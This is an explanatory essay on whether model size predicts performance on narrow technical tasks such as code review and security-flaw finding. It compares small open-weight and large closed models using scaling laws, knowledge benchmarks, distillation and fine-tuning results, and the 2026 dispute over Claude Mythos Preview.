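# Does Model Size Predict Performance on Narrow Technical Tasks? Small Open Models and Large Closed Ones

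## Model size, open weights and what counts as a match

The size of a language model usually means its number of parameters, the numerical values it learns in training. By 2026, published sizes ran from under a billion parameters to 2.8 trillion. Larger models need more memory and generally cost more to run, so it matters whether the extra parameters improve performance on specialised technical tasks, such as reviewing a change to a program or spotting a security flaw.

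That question became a public dispute in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and kept it from general release, citing its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to eleven partner organisations and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Within two days AISLE, a company that sells security tools, replied with Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort isolated the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased and reported that small, cheap models which anyone can download recovered much of the same analysis. In June the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a clear advance in writing exploits but could not tell how far Mythos Preview led at finding flaws on a fixed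 budget.

### Parameters and the memory they need

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A dense model uses all of its parameters to process each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the parameters are in parallel blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few experts for each token. Such a model has two sizes, its total parameter count and its active parameter count, which is the number of parameters it uses for any one token.

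GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has 20.9 billion total and 3.6 billion active parameters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each expert layer holds 32 experts and the router picks four, so an eighth of the 19.1 billion expert parameters, about 2.4 billion, is used for each token. The attention layers, which relate each token to the ones before it, add 0.64 billion, and the output layer adds 0.58 billion, which brings the active count to 3.6 billion. GPT-OSS-120B has 128 experts per layer, but its router also picks only four, so it has 116.8 billion total parameters and 5.1 billion active ones. It is more than five times the size of GPT-OSS-20B by total parameters, but only about 1.4 times by active parameters.

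Active parameters largely determine how much arithmetic each token takes. Total parameters determine how much memory the model needs, because the router may select any expert for the next token, so all of them have to be loaded. The memory required in gigabytes is roughly the total parameters in billions times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 16 bits, GPT-OSS-20B should need about 42 GB. The deployment study *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) measured that amount on a single GPU before the model had received any input. The active parameters alone would have taken about 7 GB. OpenAI distributes the model with its expert parameters compressed to 4.25 bits each, which reduces the file to 12.8 GiB and lets the model run in 16 GB of memory.

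A low active parameter count is therefore a poor guide to the hardware someone will need. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a programming model from Alibaba, has 3 billion active parameters, fewer than GPT-OSS-20B, but 80 billion in total. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the model takes about 51 GB of memory to run locally.

Whether total or active parameters better predict a model's ability depends on the ability being measured. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked a large set of models 1,400 factual questions and found that, among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in accuracy and active parameters for 41%. That result concerns stored facts, but reviewing code also takes reasoning, for which Li expects size to matter less, so it is safest to give both counts. The choice of count can change how a result sounds.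 Fort at one point calls GPT-OSS-20B "a 3.6B-parameter model", which is its active count, but its total is nearly six times as large.

### Size and openness are separate properties

An open-weight model is one whose parameters people can download and run on their own hardware. A closed model is available only through its developer's service or selected hosts. Both kinds come in small and large sizes.

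| | Open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | GPT-OSS-20B: 20.9 billion total, 3.6 billion active | GPT-5.4 nano: size undisclosed, sold as the smallest of its family |
| **Large** | Kimi K3: 2.8 trillion total, 104 billion active | Claude Mythos Preview: size undisclosed, restricted at launch |

Kimi K3 has open weights but is very large. The model card from its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives the counts in the table and describes a router that picks 16 of 896 experts for each token. The weights became public on 27 July 2026. Even in a 4-bit format, they take up about 1.5 terabytes, over a hundred times the size of the GPT-OSS-20B file. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a widely used program for running models, Kimi K3 barely fits on a machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs and needs at least sixteen of the B200 model.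 Most organisations could download it but not run it on equipment they already own.

GPT-5.4 nano is the reverse case. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* describes it as the "smallest, cheapest version of GPT-5.4" and lists it as available only through OpenAI's API. It may well be small enough to run on a single workstation, but customers can't run it on their own hardware.

There is no official line between small and large models, but a practical test is whether a model fits on a single data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, as GPT-OSS-120B does. By that standard, AISLE's test set was more mixed than the headline about small open models suggests. The eight models that Fort ran on the best-known flaw included DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters; Kimi K2, with a trillion total parameters; and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which is closed. The set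 also included models that are both small and open, and their results are the relevant ones for judging whether size matters.

Developers of closed models usually don't disclose parameter counts. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose, and Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, a category that includes size. One exception is Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a closed model known to have one trillion parameters. Outsiders also estimate the sizes of closed models, though Li's estimates have a margin of error of about threefold in either direction.

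In practice, then, price and product tier stand in for size. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview, after the initial credits, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. GPT-5.4 nano costs $0.20 and $1.25. It is reasonable to infer that Mythos Preview is larger, but not that it is a hundred times larger, because price also depends on the hardware, the number of customers sharing it and the seller's margin. Prices also change within a tier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 nano* page lists an input price four times that of the earlier GPT-5 nano, and OpenAI has not published a parameter count for either model. Tier names are somewhat more dependable, but only for ranking models within one family.

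### What else changes in a comparison

GPT-OSS-20B and Mythos Preview differ in at least five ways. A tester who runs both on the same code therefore can't attribute the result to size or openness alone, whether the models do equally well or one does better.

- **Size.** One has 20.9 billion total parameters and the other an unknown number, presumably much larger.
- **Openness.** This cannot change an answer by itself, since the same parameters compute the same thing whether or not the public can download them. It does change what surrounds the model. A closed service may refuse requests or divert them to another model, which matters a good deal in security work. When Moonshot, which sells access to Kimi K3, ran an in-house programming benchmark that included security tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of the 80.
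- **Release date.** Mythos Preview came out eight months after GPT-OSS-20B, and training methods improve quickly. Li estimates that, at a fixed parameter count, open-weight models gained about two percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.
- **Training data.** Two companies assembled the data separately, and a model that has seen more code, or more security reports, has an advantage that its parameter count does not reveal.
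- **Reasoning effort.** Many current models have a setting that controls how much intermediate reasoning they write before they answer. More reasoning usually raises scores, along with cost and waiting time.

The last item is easy to overlook and can reverse a ranking. OpenAI tested both GPT-OSS models at three effort levels on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model has to fix real problems reported in open-source projects. GPT-OSS-20B solved 37.4% at low effort, 53.2% at medium and 60.7% at high. GPT-OSS-120B solved 47.9%, 52.6% and 62.4%. The small model at high effort therefore beats the large one at medium by 8.1 points. At equal effort, the large model leads by 10.5 points at low, trails by 0.6 at medium and leads by 1.7 at high.

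Default settings make this kind of mismatch likely. GPT-5.4 nano does no extra reasoning unless the user turns it on, but OpenAI's launch scores come from the highest reasoning setting. A team that tests the model with its default settings is therefore testing a different configuration from the one OpenAI reported.

The harness can also differ between models. This is the software that selects a model's input, gives it tools, repeats its runs and filters its answers. In Moonshot's comparison table, Kimi K3 mostly runs in Moonshot's own harness, and the Claude and GPT models often run in Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The harness made little difference on one programming benchmark, where Kimi K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's harness and 67.3 with a simpler public one, but it may matter more for other models or tasks.

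A clean test of size would compare models that differ only in parameter count. The models would come from one developer, be released together and be trained on the same data. They would run at the same reasoning effort, in the same harness, on the same cases and for the same number of attempts. The two GPT-OSS models come close, but OpenAI used almost ten times as much GPU time to train the larger one. A clean test of openness would compare the same weights run on private hardware and through a commercial service.

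A company choosing a code reviewer doesn't need such a controlled comparison. It is choosing a combination of size, data, date and settings, and an uncontrolled test on its own code can show which combination works better. Such a test can't show whether parameter count matters, but much of the argument after April 2026 moved from conclusions about which combination works better to conclusions about parameter count.

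### Narrow tasks and how to score them

A narrow task here means one with a bounded input and a checkable output, such as flagging the bugs in one code change or deciding whether a given function contains a security flaw. Designing and building a new application over several weeks is not narrow, because there is no clear limit to the relevant material and people can reasonably disagree about whether the result is good.

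Security tests that sound alike can differ greatly in how narrowly they define the task. An isolated-function test gives the model the function that contains the flaw. In a whole-codebase search, the model or its harness must also work out where to look, perhaps among many thousands of files. AISLE ran the first kind of test, as Fort acknowledges, while Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview concerned the second.

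Scoring begins with recall, the share of real flaws that a reviewer finds, and precision, the share of the reviewer's reports that identify real flaws. A false alarm is a report of a flaw that doesn't exist.

Take a program with 10 real bugs. A model files 8 reports, of which 6 are correct and 2 are false alarms. Its precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Its recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Testers often combine the two in a single figure called F1, the harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low:

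F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 67%

A second model reviewing the same program might file 14 reports and get 8 right. Its precision would be 57%, its recall 80% and its F1 again 67%, so the two models would tie on a leaderboard that ranks by F1. A developer would notice the difference within a day, because the second model finds two more bugs but raises six false alarms instead of two. Which model is better depends on how serious a missed bug would be and who has to read the reports.

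Precision and recall are each easy to inflate on their own. A program that labelled every function as flawed would have perfect recall, and it would also have perfect precision if the test contained only flawed functions. A high score shows that a model can tell flawed code from sound code only if the test includes both.

A tester should call a small model a match for a large one only if the two have similar precision and recall on the same cases, and there are enough cases to rule out luck. Ten bugs are too few, because finding one more raises recall by ten percentage points, and the same model may find that bug on one run and miss it on the next.

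## The case that larger models do better on narrow tasks too

Two findings suggest that a larger model will do better even on a narrow task such as checking one function. In controlled training experiments, models with more parameters predict text better, and source code, bug reports and technical manuals are all text. Larger models also retain more facts, including obscure ones that a specialised task may depend on. If this is right, when a small model ties with a large one on a narrow test, the test cases were probably too easy or too few to show the difference.

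### What the scaling formula predicts

In the main phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss is a measure of its error, which falls as the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to just over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their final losses. Researchers call it the Chinchilla formula, after a model that the team then built on its findings:

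L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the loss added by limited model size, and B/D^b is the loss added by limited data. E, A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the results.

The original constants for size are A = 406.4 and a = 0.3392. They give these size terms for models with 20 billion and 200 billion parameters:

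20 billion: 406.4 ÷ (2 × 10^10)^0.3392 ≈ 0.130

200 billion: 406.4 ÷ (2 × 10^11)^0.3392 ≈ 0.060

The size term falls by 54%, and any other tenfold increase in parameters would cut it by the same share.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published graph and found that the original fit was flawed because the fitting software had stopped too early. With their estimates of A = 482.01 and a = 0.3478, a tenfold increase in model size cuts the size term by 55%, from 0.126 to 0.057. The correction mostly affected the floor and the data term, and the new size constants differ from the old ones by no more than chance would explain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis against perturbations and found that its advice on balancing size against data held up.

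The floor makes up most of the loss, so halving the size term reduces the total by much less than half. If both models train on 10 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives losses of 1.98 and 1.91, a difference of 3.5%. Because loss is a logarithm, that drop of 0.07 means the larger model gives the actual next token about 7% more probability on average. This advantage compounds with each token, so the larger model gives a 100-token passage about a thousand times more probability.

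More training data can make up for a model's smaller size only to a point. A 20-billion-parameter model trained on unlimited text would still have a size term of 0.126 in its loss. A 200-billion-parameter model would match that loss after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens with the corrected constants, or about 16 trillion with the original ones.

These figures extrapolate well beyond the models used to fit the formula. The formula also describes dense models, so it doesn't specify whether N should be the total or active parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model. Its constants were estimated from one training method and one body of text. It supports comparing a small model with a larger one from the same family, but not comparing two companies' models released a year apart.

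### From lower loss to better task scores

A buyer cares about recall and precision, which are much less regular than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study to see how often task scores followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, fitted closely. In the rest, scores got worse as loss improved, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed low before a sudden improvement. Details of the test could change the pattern. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in one group's experiments but improved steadily in another's, which used a different number of answer choices, among other differences.

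Loss can fall smoothly without task scores rising smoothly. Loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, while a code reviewer's verdict may depend on only a few tokens, so a model can improve on ordinary prose without improving on pointer arithmetic. Results also depend on which text is used to measure loss. When Lourie and colleagues measured it on program code instead of web pages, the ranking of two sets of training data on one task reversed.

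Scoring can also turn gradual progress into a jump. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, all of which must be right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task in about 1% of attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds in about 12%. On a multiple-choice question, the score doesn't change until the model gives the right answer a higher probability than any wrong one.

The 39% is the share of tasks on which improvement was easy to extrapolate, not the share on which larger models did better. A sudden jump in performance is also a gain from scale, and a small model may be below the size at which it happens. But the tasks with no trend, or with falling scores, count against the view that larger models do better on narrow tasks, and nobody can tell from a parameter count which kind of task code review is.

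One reply is that a more flexible method can still predict irregular curves. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), whose team includes all three researchers behind the 2025 critique, trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 training runs, each scored on 66 tasks. The network uses a model's task scores from the first 20% of a new run, and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, to forecast its scores for the rest of the run. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve to average loss, had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. A version of the network that saw only averaged probabilities did worse, which supports the idea that averaging discards useful information.

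This answers part of the objection. Task performance follows patterns that a program can learn. The network trained only on runs of models with up to a billion parameters, but the patterns carried over to models of up to 12 billion. However, the forecasts depend on a model's own earlier scores, which someone choosing between finished products doesn't have. Their accuracy also varied by task, with an average error of 0.5 points on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, and 5.3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

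The case for size can also rest on a weaker link between loss and ability. In October 2026, Lourie, Cho and colleagues, in *Small-Scale Experiments*, drew on earlier findings that models with the same loss on the same training data have the same abilities, even when those abilities can't be predicted. If so, a larger model that reaches a lower loss on the same data is a different and usually more capable model. However, this argument requires the models to share training data, and competing models rarely do.

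### Why rare facts take parameters

The storage argument is more direct, because it concerns how much a model can remember. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main measurements. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies and found that they stored about 2 bits of factual information per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random data, which a model can only memorise, and estimates about 3.6 bits per parameter.

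GPT-OSS-20B could store about 42 billion bits (5.2 gigabytes) at 2 bits per parameter, or 9.4 gigabytes at 3.6 bits. Li estimates that the founding year of an institution takes about 9 bits once the rough era is known, so even the lower capacity would be enough for over four billion such dates. But the same parameters also have to store grammar, programming languages and methods of reasoning, and most obscure facts appear far fewer than 1,000 times in the training text.

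*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how model size and repetition in the training text interact. A model has to store more concepts than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap and interfere with each other. It can recall a fact only if the fact's signal is stronger than this interference. Repetition strengthens the signal and additional parameters reduce the interference, so a small model can recall common facts, but recalling rare ones takes a larger model.

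The rate of 2 to 4 bits reflects current training methods and may not be a physical limit. Basareh and colleagues trained very small transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, tuning the training settings carefully and showing the models each fact up to 40,000 times. The width a model needed to memorise every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, much more slowly than earlier experiments suggested. However, their parameter count excludes the embedding table, which has a separate row of parameters for every entity and so grew with the set of facts. Developers also can't repeat every obscure fact 40,000 times, so the result weakens the theoretical argument more than the practical one.

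### Measuring what models know

Li's benchmark, Incompressible Knowledge Probes, tests the storage argument on finished models. Li, chief scientist of the AI assistant company Pine AI, wrote 1,400 questions whose answers a model must remember because it can't work them out. The answers include founding years, geographical details and the research areas of little-known computer scientists.

Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200, using six reference models of increasing ability, from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third reference model gets it right and the second doesn't. The seventh tier is for questions that none of them gets right. Li then removed ambiguous questions, such as those about researchers who share a name, which left 1,311. A model's score is the average of its accuracy in the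 seven tiers.

Li then compared scores with known sizes for 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91), and each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points. Total parameters predicted scores better than active parameters did, probably because facts are spread across all the experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

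Size helped most with moderately obscure facts. A tenfold increase in size added 7 points in the easiest tier, where even small models did well, and 30 points in the fourth. It added only 2 points in the seventh, because hardly any model knew the answers.

Newer models recalled facts no better than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33), far below the 1.3 points implied by the densing law, a proposed rule for how quickly small models catch up. Extra reasoning also made little difference, adding an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of settings. A recent 20-billion-parameter model therefore probably won't know much more than its predecessor, even if it reasons much better.

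The close fit is partly due to how Li built the test. The stronger reference models are also larger, and Li dropped the roughly 15% of candidate questions that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. Size is a poor guide to knowledge on those questions. But size also predicts scores on tests without this filter. On SimpleQA, an existing set of factual questions, it explained 90% of the variation among the ten open-weight models for which Li found published scores.

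Smith and colleagues found further support when they asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked automatically whether the references existed. Across 16 dense models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, model size and the amount of published work on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in the quality of the references. Within single model families, they explained 74% to 94%. This increase is consistent with developers' choices about data and training also affecting recall.

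### Estimates for closed models

Li also estimated the sizes of closed models from their scores by using the relationship in reverse. The threefold margin of error makes the estimated ranges wide, and each range is meant to contain the true size 90% of the time.

| Model | Questions answered | Central estimate | 90% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
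| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| Grok-4 | 76.6% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.1% | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 1.1 trillion | 0.3 to 3.4 trillion |
| Qwen3-Max | 68.4% | 0.6 trillion | 0.2 to 1.9 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.2 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

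Qwen3-Max provides a check because its size is known to be a trillion parameters, which is inside the band but well above the central estimate. The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 is almost certainly too low. The test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, and later Claude Opus models refuse more often, so their estimated sizes fall with each release. Estimates for models that refuse often are best read as lower bounds. The bands at the top of the table are probably too narrow, because Li had very few open models above a trillion parameters to calibrate against.

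The central estimates have also changed a great deal. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the paper's code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to its description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they also considered unreliable. Li agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and changed the scoring in the revised version. Sturgeon and Chan still found the relationship between size and knowledge, and no improvement over time.

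These estimates make it likely that the leading closed models are tens or hundreds of times larger than GPT-OSS-20B in total parameters. They don't resolve the April 2026 dispute, because Li's list of major models doesn't include Claude Mythos Preview.

### Which narrow tasks need rare facts

Many narrow tasks depend little on obscure knowledge. A reviewer can notice that a loop runs one step too far using only the code and a good understanding of a common programming language, and every current coding model is trained on large amounts of code in such languages. The storage argument applies when correctness depends on something outside the code. An obscure library may require its caller to release memory, or a rarely used network protocol may require messages in a certain order. A model can't detect that code breaks such a rule if it has no information about the rule.

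Popularity only partly predicts which rules a model will recall. Li found that recall depended on how often the training text stated the specific fact. Models recalled the names of well-known institutions and landmarks much better than their founding years, because most mentions leave out the year. The same is probably true of software. Thousands of pages may name a library while only its manual describes what one of its functions does when it fails.

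Retrieval can supply much of this. A harness can find the relevant page of a manual and put it in the model's input, so the model only has to read the rule. Mallen and colleagues, cited by Smith and colleagues, found that models' own memory was reliable only for popular subjects and that retrieval helped with the rest. If a library is well documented, a small model given the right page may therefore do as well as a large one that remembers it.

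But a model that decides when to search must first recognise that it doesn't know the answer. In Li's test, Google's smaller Gemma models gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 89% to 97% of questions beyond their knowledge. The small versions of GPT-5 did so on 3% to 4%. This difference comes from training, not size, and it makes some small models much better candidates for retrieval than others. Retrieval also doesn't help when nobody has written the rule down, or when a model reviewing code needs to connect it with a similar fault in another project but has no reason to search for that fault.

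### Direct comparisons on technical tasks

*Doc2CI* (Ghaleb, 2026) tested models on a task in which obscure rules matter. Continuous integration services automatically build and test a program whenever someone changes it, and each has its own configuration file format. Ghaleb took 3,363 descriptions from the documentation of four services and asked models to write the matching configuration. He tested 14 open-weight models with 7 billion to 34 billion parameters, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose sizes are undisclosed.

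Ghaleb then judged a sample of 385 outputs by hand. An output was usable if it would do what the description asked with no more than trivial edits.

| Models | Usable output |
|---|---|
| 7 to 8 billion parameters | 34.7% |
| 9 to 15 billion | 40.0% |
| Over 15 billion | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 50.0% |

The steady rise is consistent with the case for size, but the sample is small. The percentages correspond to 42 usable outputs out of 121, 48 out of 120, 45 out of 96 and 24 out of 48. The difference between the smallest and largest open models is 12 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 25, so it could be due to chance. The closed models' lead over the largest open ones is even less certain.

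The results of automatic checks on all outputs were mixed. The smallest open models followed the service's formal rules in 68% of outputs, the middle group in 63% and the largest in 79%. GPT-4.1 reached 88%, and the best open model, with 32 billion parameters, reached 83%. Similarity to the documentation's examples hardly changed with size.

The choice of service made a bigger difference than the size of the model. In the hand-judged sample, 56% of outputs for Travis CI were usable, against 27% for CircleCI. Some models wrote CircleCI files in the format of GitHub Actions, a much more common service, which is an error consistent with the storage argument. When Ghaleb used each service's formal rules to repair the outputs, with no further training, the share that followed those rules rose from 71% to 94%. A file can follow the rules and still do the wrong thing, so not all of that 94% were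 necessarily usable.

For writing code, the evidence that larger models do better is clearer within model families than between them. In *Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation*, Hasan, Waseem and colleagues (2025) tested 20 open models with 0.4 billion to 9 billion parameters on three sets of short Python problems. Eight families included more than one size, and in all eight the larger model solved more problems on the first attempt.

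| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder | 0.4 billion: 1% | 2.7 billion: 3% |
| InCoder | 1.3 billion: 6% | 6.7 billion: 10% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion: 43% | 6.7 billion: 56% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 1.3 billion: 53% | 6.7 billion: 67% |
| Yi-Coder | 1.5 billion: 49% | 9 billion: 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 1.5 billion: 54% | 7 billion: 65% |
| CodeGemma | 2 billion: 28% | 7 billion: 49% |
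| StarCoder2 | 3 billion: 42% | 7 billion: 47% |

This is the best direct evidence here that size helps when developer and training are similar. It covers models from 2022 to 2024 that are all small by current standards, so it can't show whether the gains continue at 20 billion parameters and beyond. They may shrink, since the larger of the two GPT-OSS models led by only 1.7 points on SWE-bench Verified at high reasoning effort. Hasan and colleagues also estimate that a 10% improvement can take nearly four times as much GPU memory.

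Between model families, size predicted performance much less well. Models with up to 1.5 billion parameters solved 35% of the problems on average, and those with 2 billion to 3 billion solved 32%. Models above 3 billion solved 49%, but their lead over the smallest group on first attempts was not statistically significant. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder solved 54%, while Meta's 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama solved 37%.

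## The case that training for the task can replace size

Qwen2.5-Coder beat CodeLlama on those Python problems with less than a quarter as many parameters, most likely because Alibaba trained it better. A small model can gain on a larger one through better general training, distillation (learning from a stronger model's outputs), or training on the task itself. If these gains are big enough, a code-review model's parameter count matters much less than its training.

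### Better general training

A developer can improve the main phase of training without adding parameters by collecting more text, filtering out poor material, adding more code and mathematics, and training small models on far more tokens than before. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, that increase alone lowers the loss by about 0.04 at any model size, while going from 20 billion to 200 billion parameters lowers it by 0.07. More data of the same quality therefore compensates for over half of that tenfold difference in size. Better data and methods can compensate for more, because they change the constants in the formula.

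Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, proposed a way to measure the combined effect, which they call capability density:

capability density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters that a model in a fixed reference family would need to get the same test scores. To estimate it, the researchers trained six reference models with 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters. They fitted one curve from size to loss and another from loss to test scores, then used both curves in reverse to convert a model's score into a size. A model's density is its effective parameter count divided by its actual one. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores like a 12-billion-parameter reference model therefore has a density of 3, which is roughly what they found for MiniCPM-3-4B. Llama 1, released in February 2023, had a density below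 0.1.

Across 29 open-weight models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the highest density (capability per parameter) achieved to date doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend called the densing law. Mistral-7B came out on 27 September 2023 and MiniCPM-2.4B came out 4.2 months later, on 1 February 2024. At that rate, density would have grown by a factor of 2^(4.2/3.3) ≈ 2.4 between the two releases, so a model as good as Mistral-7B should have needed only 7 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 2.9 billion parameters. MiniCPM had 2.4 billion and scored about as well.

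Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports that the doubling time barely changed, at 3.5 months, when the researchers later extended the analysis to 51 models released up to April 2025. This isn't independent confirmation, and the team also develops the MiniCPM models, which supply the worked example and the training data for the reference family. AIMultiple, an industry analyst, tracked 99 models up to October 2026 and found that capability per unit of resources grew by 105% in 2026, after 362% in 2025, whereas the densing law implies growth of more than 1,000% a year. But AIMultiple divides test scores directly by active parameters, training compute and price, so its figures suggest that progress is uneven but can't refute the law.

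Sturgeon and Chan, who checked Li's work on factual knowledge, also distrust the densing law. They object to its tiny in-house reference models and point out that small models may have improved because developers put more compute into them. The second point matters little to a buyer today, but it affects how long the trend can last, since extra data can't remove the loss that comes from limited size. The law also fails for rare facts, which Li found newer models recall no better than older models of the same size. Sturgeon and Chan accept, however, that scores on general tests such as MMLU and HumanEval have improved at fixed size, often dramatically.

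Recent Qwen models show that one generation can have a large effect. The blog post *Small coding models on Terminal-Bench 2* (2026) collects leaderboard scores on a benchmark in which models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 40.5% |
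| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 59.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 51.5% |

Within the older Qwen3.5 generation, the largest model beat the 27-billion-parameter one by 10.9 points. The next generation's 27-billion-parameter model beat its predecessor of the same size by 17.7 points. Alibaba's newer training therefore raised the score more than a fifteenfold increase in total size did.

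Qwen3.6-27B uses less memory than the much larger Qwen3.5-397B but doesn't reduce computation, since it has more active parameters. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a better example of efficiency because it has fewer total and active parameters than Qwen3.5-397B and scores only one point lower.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a model called the student trains on the outputs of a stronger model called the teacher. The developer collects a large set of problems, has the teacher answer them, usually with its reasoning written out, and removes wrong or malformed answers. The student then trains on the remaining text the same way it trained on ordinary text. If the developer has the teacher's weights, the student can also learn from the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, which carries more information than the chosen token alone.

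Training on a teacher model's worked examples helps because ordinary text rarely explains how an expert reached a conclusion. A bug report may identify the faulty line without describing the ten places the reviewer checked first. A teacher model can produce thousands of examples that include those steps.

Distillation doesn't reliably make a model exceptional for its size, however. Xiao and colleagues compared five compressed models with their larger originals. Developers had made the compressed models by distillation and, in some cases, pruning, which removes less important parts of a model. Only one, Gemma-2-9B, had a higher capability density than its original. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the others weren't trained for long enough.

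Student models may also inherit gaps from their teachers. In a joint test by the British and American governments' AI institutes, published by NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack. The best US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 is a large model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for its lower score. A closed model that refuses security requests gives a student no worked solutions to learn from, which would leave this kind of gap. Outsiders don't know exactly what Moonshot trained it on, so this explanation is a guess.

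### Practice on the task itself

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of one kind of task, each paired with a good answer. It can be very cheap, because a developer can leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*, which promotes the company's own security system, cites LoRA Land, an earlier project that produced 25 specialised versions of Mistral-7B for under $8 each. These versions beat GPT-4 on a number of the tasks they were built for.

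Reinforcement learning can train a model without example answers if a program can score the model's attempts. The model tries the same problem several times, and training makes the choices in its above-average attempts more likely and those in its below-average attempts less likely. Suppose four attempts to locate a flaw score 0, 0, 0.4 and 1. The average is 0.35, so training strongly reinforces the last attempt, slightly reinforces the third and discourages the first two. This method suits narrow tasks because a program can check the answers.

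The clearest before-and-after comparison comes from IBM. In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 4 billion to 20 billion parameters for security work. In one of their tests, a model reads a vulnerability record and names the underlying type of weakness. AISLE cites IBM's results for the 4-billion and 20-billion-parameter models as support for its own approach.

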